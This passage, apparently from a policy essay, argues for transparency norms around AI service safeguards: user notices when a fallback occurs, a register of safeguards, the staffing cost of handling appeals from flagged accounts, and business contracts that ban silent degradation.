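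Notices at the point of use are more likely to reach ordinary customers because they explain something that has just happened. Too many would train people to ignore them, as cookie banners have. But if fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback, a person with 20 sessions a month would see about one notice a month at most. A notice shouldn't require a click unless the user has a decision to make.

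### What the norms would cost

Labs already record most of what a register would contain, because their engineers need to know which safeguards are running. Appeals take more work. The illustrative detector above flags 5,895 accounts. If that happened every month, a tenth of the owners appealed and each appeal took 15 minutes, staff would spend about 147 hours a month on appeals, roughly one full-time job. A service with a million accounts could afford that. A small developer with few safeguards could keep its register in a text file and join others in paying for an outside review.

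Competition may be a bigger obstacle. A lab that discloses its safeguards can lose some trust, while a rival that hides similar ones may look less restrictive until someone finds them. Large business customers could reduce this disadvantage by writing the norms into their contracts, starting with a ban on silent degradation and a requirement to list all the data a client sends. Labs that agreed would have something to gain from openness, and labs that refused would have to explain why to the customers' lawyers.
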